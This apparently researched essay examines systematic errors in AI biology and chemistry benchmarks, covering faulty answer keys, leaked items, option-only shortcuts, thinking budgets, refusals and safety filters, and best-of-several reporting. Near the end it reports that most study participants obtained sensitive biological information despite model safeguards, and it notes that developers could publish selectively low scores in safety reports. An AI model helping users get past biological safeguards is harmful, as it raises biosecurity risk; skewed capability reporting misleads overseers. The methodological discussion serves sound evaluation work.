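Suppose a model could answer 60% of a 1,273-item biology test correctly, but a safety filter blocks one question in six and the evaluator marks every blocked question wrong. The model scores 50%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 53%. The interval is calculated correctly, but the model's real ability is far outside it. If the evaluator repeats the test, the filter blocks the same questions and the score is again about 50%.

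Chance in the choice of items or in the model's answers is random error. It raises some scores and lowers others, so it averages out over more items and runs. The filter causes systematic error, which moves every score in the same direction. More data narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value. The two kinds of error combine as follows:

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\text{standard error}^2 + \text{systematic error}^2}$$

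Here the standard error is 1.4 points and the systematic error is 10, so the typical error is 10.1 points. A test four times as long would reduce the typical error only to 10.0.

The missing 10 points are an error only if the score is meant to measure what the model can do without the filter. The 50% score is correct as a description of what the public gets from the filtered product.

### Wrong answer keys

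One question in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, asks which of four options is a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The answer key lists the destruction of the ozone layer, which isn't a living factor. The correct answer is a sudden drop in the animal food supply, as *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) explains, so a model that knows the biology is marked wrong. Ambiguous questions can have the same effect, and so can grading software that rejects a correct answer because of its format. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for all three faults in nine benchmarks, including MMLU's chemistry questions.

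The best-studied case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. FutureHouse checked its text-only chemistry and biology questions with experts and its own literature-search software. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post that quotes the review, reports that published evidence directly contradicted 29% ± 3.7% of the answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, puts the number of questions at 321 and adds that the literature supported about half the answers, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse labelled its margin as a 95% interval, but the basic formula gives ±5.0 for 321 questions, so it must have used another method.

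Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, responded with its own check of biology, chemistry and health questions. It reported an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Neither company was neutral, since FutureHouse was using its own product and Scale AI was checking its own test.

The way HLE was built probably made wrong answer keys more common. It accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model's answer will usually be marked wrong if the key is wrong. Reviewers didn't have to fully verify an answer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that describes HLE, reports more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that models would fail, of which about 13,000 succeeded. If each attempt was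 a separate question, and 5% of them (about 3,500) had wrong keys and were all failed by the models, then wrong keys would make up 27% of the 13,000.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these errors affect scores. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. On the text-only questions, the revisions raised models' scores by about 8 to 11 points. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, so the errors had not affected every model equally. The researchers used leading models to help find mistakes, which may have moved some answer keys towards the models' answers, although experts made the final decisions.

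The hardest questions also seem more likely to be faulty. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewers audited the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones. A developer with little time to check questions could start with those that every strong model gets wrong.

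### How wrong keys create a ceiling

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of a test's 198 questions. A model that always gives the scientifically correct answer scores 188 out of 198, or 94.9%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key.

Suppose two models both answer the same 180 of the 188 sound questions correctly. The first model also answers the other ten correctly, but gets no credit because their answer keys are wrong. The second matches six of the wrong keys, either because it shares the question writers' misconceptions or because it saw the answers in its training data. The first model scores 90.9% and the second 93.9%. Their scores differ on only those six questions, all in the second model's favour, so the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.016. The difference is statistically significant even though the second model knows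 less science.

Many biology tests are in this range. By mid-2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, leaving VCT as the only one of the three most common public tests with much room for higher scores. An evaluator should have an expert check the items on which the models differ (only six in this example) before drawing conclusions from a 3-point gap near the top of a test.

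### Leaked items and shortcuts

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by repeating them. The size of this effect on biology and chemistry tests is largely unknown, but leaks are plausible. When Zhang and colleagues studied novices, a few participants found HLE and LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting HLE data early. Training data could include the same web pages, and a model with a search tool could find them during the test.

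Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for detecting contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen some of the public questions before.

A model can also get an item right without reading the question. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology items, so always picking it scores well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

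*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested three models on the 1,273 WMDP biology items, showing them only the answer options. Each model scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 items, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. Another model, trained for the paper and shown the full questions, scored 73% on those 405 items. Leaving them out lowers its overall score from 53% to 43%.

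Shortcuts may not explain that whole drop, because the 405 items could also be easier. A model that knows biology can sometimes use that knowledge to tell which option is true without seeing the question. To distinguish this from a shortcut, *BenchMarker* (2026) has models answer from the options alone and then try to reconstruct the question. If they pick the right answer but reconstruct a different question, the item probably has a shortcut.

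### Prompts, tools and thinking budgets

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a score as the result of a model, a test version, a prompt, a computing budget and a grading method. Even with the same model, changing any of the other four can change the score.

The answer format can affect scores a great deal, as when o3 scored 15 points lower on the harder version of VCT. Familiarity with a format seems to matter less. *Deep Ignorance* gave two of its models extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and each model's score on the 868 remaining items rose by about 2 points.

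The thinking budget limits how much text a model can write before it answers. On HLE, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and then fell. The researchers grouped answers by length instead of assigning budgets, so accuracy may have fallen because models write more on questions they can't solve. A low budget can still make a model look weaker than it is. Costa adds that a fixed budget can change the order of models, because some gain more from extra computation than others.

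Tools such as web search or a code interpreter can also raise a score. A test without tools may therefore underestimate what a model can do for someone who has them.

### Refusals

Refusals can cause even larger shifts. The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer any question that Fable 5 refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 93.18% with this method and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the first combines two models and the second combines knowledge with willingness to answer.

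The public product similarly sends biology requests flagged by a safety classifier to Claude Opus 5 instead of Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A provider can therefore change a product's biology score by adjusting the filter, without changing the model. In most of the setups tested in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology tasks, most refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model's own reasoning.

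Refusals affect some tests and models far more than others. Reflection AI reports that the models it tested responded as expected to 97% to 100% of 144 harmless biology prompts. Of 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse, the strictest model refused 77%, and most of the others refused less than 36%. On a test close to dangerous topics, a cautious model could therefore score lower than a permissive one that knows less.

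### Reporting the best of several results

In the earlier example, a model averages 60% on 322 items, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. The best of ten runs would score about 62.5% on average. If a developer instead counted an item as right when any of the ten attempts succeeded, the same model would score 76%, because it would almost always get each of its 103 uncertain items right at least once. "Best of ten" could mean either method, so developers have to state which one they used.

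Reporting the highest result, as with Anthropic's snapshots of Claude Opus 5, is reasonable in a safety test but misleading as evidence of progress if the older model's score is an average. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether a figure is a mean or a maximum. They also warn about selective reporting, citing research that found companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. In a safety report, a developer could instead select low scores, for example by publishing only those it got with safeguards switched on.

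### Does an interval give false precision?

The table compares some of these shifts with the 95% margin of error for a single score, in percentage points.

| Change | Test | Shift in score | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting questions and keys | HLE, text-only | 8 to 11 | About 2 |
| Removing items that models answered from the options alone | WMDP, biology | 10 | 2.7 |
| Counting refusals as failures instead of using a second model | GPQA Diamond | 38 | 7 |
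| Extra training on the format | WMDP, biology (868 items) | 2 | 3.3 |

The first three rows support the view that sampling error is a minor problem. A reader who sees "53% ± 2.7" will probably assume that the true figure is within a few points of 53%, although removing the suspect items would lower the score by 10 points. Longer tests make this worse because their narrower intervals look more authoritative. Costa similarly argues that forecasts of AI progress need an uncertainty model that includes changes in the measuring instrument.

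An interval that covers only sampling error is still worth reporting, because a bare "53%" looks even more precise than "53% ± 2.7". The interval is also easy to compute, and it gives an approximate minimum for the total uncertainty, which will rarely be smaller than the sampling error alone. If sampling error makes a gap on VCT too small to rank two models, checking the answer key won't change that.

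Evaluators also need confidence intervals for their estimates of systematic errors, to judge whether those results could have come from chance. The 2-point gain from format training is smaller than its sampling margin, so it could be luck, although two models gained similar amounts. FutureHouse put a margin on its estimate of the error rate for the same reason.

Systematic errors partly cancel when two models take the same test under the same conditions. Correcting HLE raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.8 points and GPT-5.2's by 10.0, but changed the gap between them by only 2.2 points. The critics' argument is therefore weaker for comparisons between models than for single scores.

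The critics are right about long tests, comparisons with a fixed threshold or a human baseline, and comparisons between scores that different companies measured in different ways, where a systematic error of several points can easily be larger than the interval. The defenders are right about short tests and small differences between models tested under identical conditions. On the 33 public Cloning Scenarios items, the margin near a score of 50% is 17 points, which is larger than most of the shifts in the table. Refusals are an exception because they can lower one model's score without changing the other's, even under identical conditions.

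### Reporting both kinds of error

A developer can give the interval, add results under other conditions and say plainly what remains uncovered. For the filtered model in the opening example, the report could read:

> The model answered 50.0% of 1,273 items correctly in one run. The 95% Wilson interval, 47.3% to 52.8%, covers uncertainty from the choice of items. A safety filter blocked 212 items, which count as wrong. With the filter off, the model scored 60.0% (57.3% to 62.7%). Neither interval covers errors in the answer key, items leaked into training data, or the effect of a different prompt or thinking budget.

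An outside tester who can't turn off the filter can still report lower and upper limits on the score. On this test, the model would score 50% if it would have got all 212 blocked items wrong, and 67% if it would have got them all right. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) instead plots scores corrected for refusals, with 95% bootstrap intervals, for its biology tasks. It marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half the samples, and uses a second mark for refusal rates of 90% or more.

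Other checks can turn part of the final warning into a number:

- Experts can review a random sample of the items. If they find 3 wrong keys in 50, the Wilson interval for the share of wrong keys runs from 2% to 16%.
- The model can take the test with only the answer options, which shows how much it could gain from shortcuts.
- A private set of similar questions can reveal whether the model has seen the public ones.
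- Running the test with a second prompt and a larger thinking budget shows how sensitive the score is to those choices.

A report that claims one model is better than another should apply the same checks to both. STREAM already covers part of this, because its criteria include which safeguards were active and what happened under alternative conditions.

### From a test score to real-world risk

Even without these errors, a score would measure how well a model answers test questions, not the ability to cause harm. Ho and Berg point out that multiple-choice tests generally leave out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. In ProtocolQA, models look for errors that the benchmark's makers inserted into public protocols, but someone in a laboratory could look up the correct version.

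People may also get less from a model than its score suggests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, though those novices were still about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards, so a score lowered by refusals may understate how much help a determined user could get.
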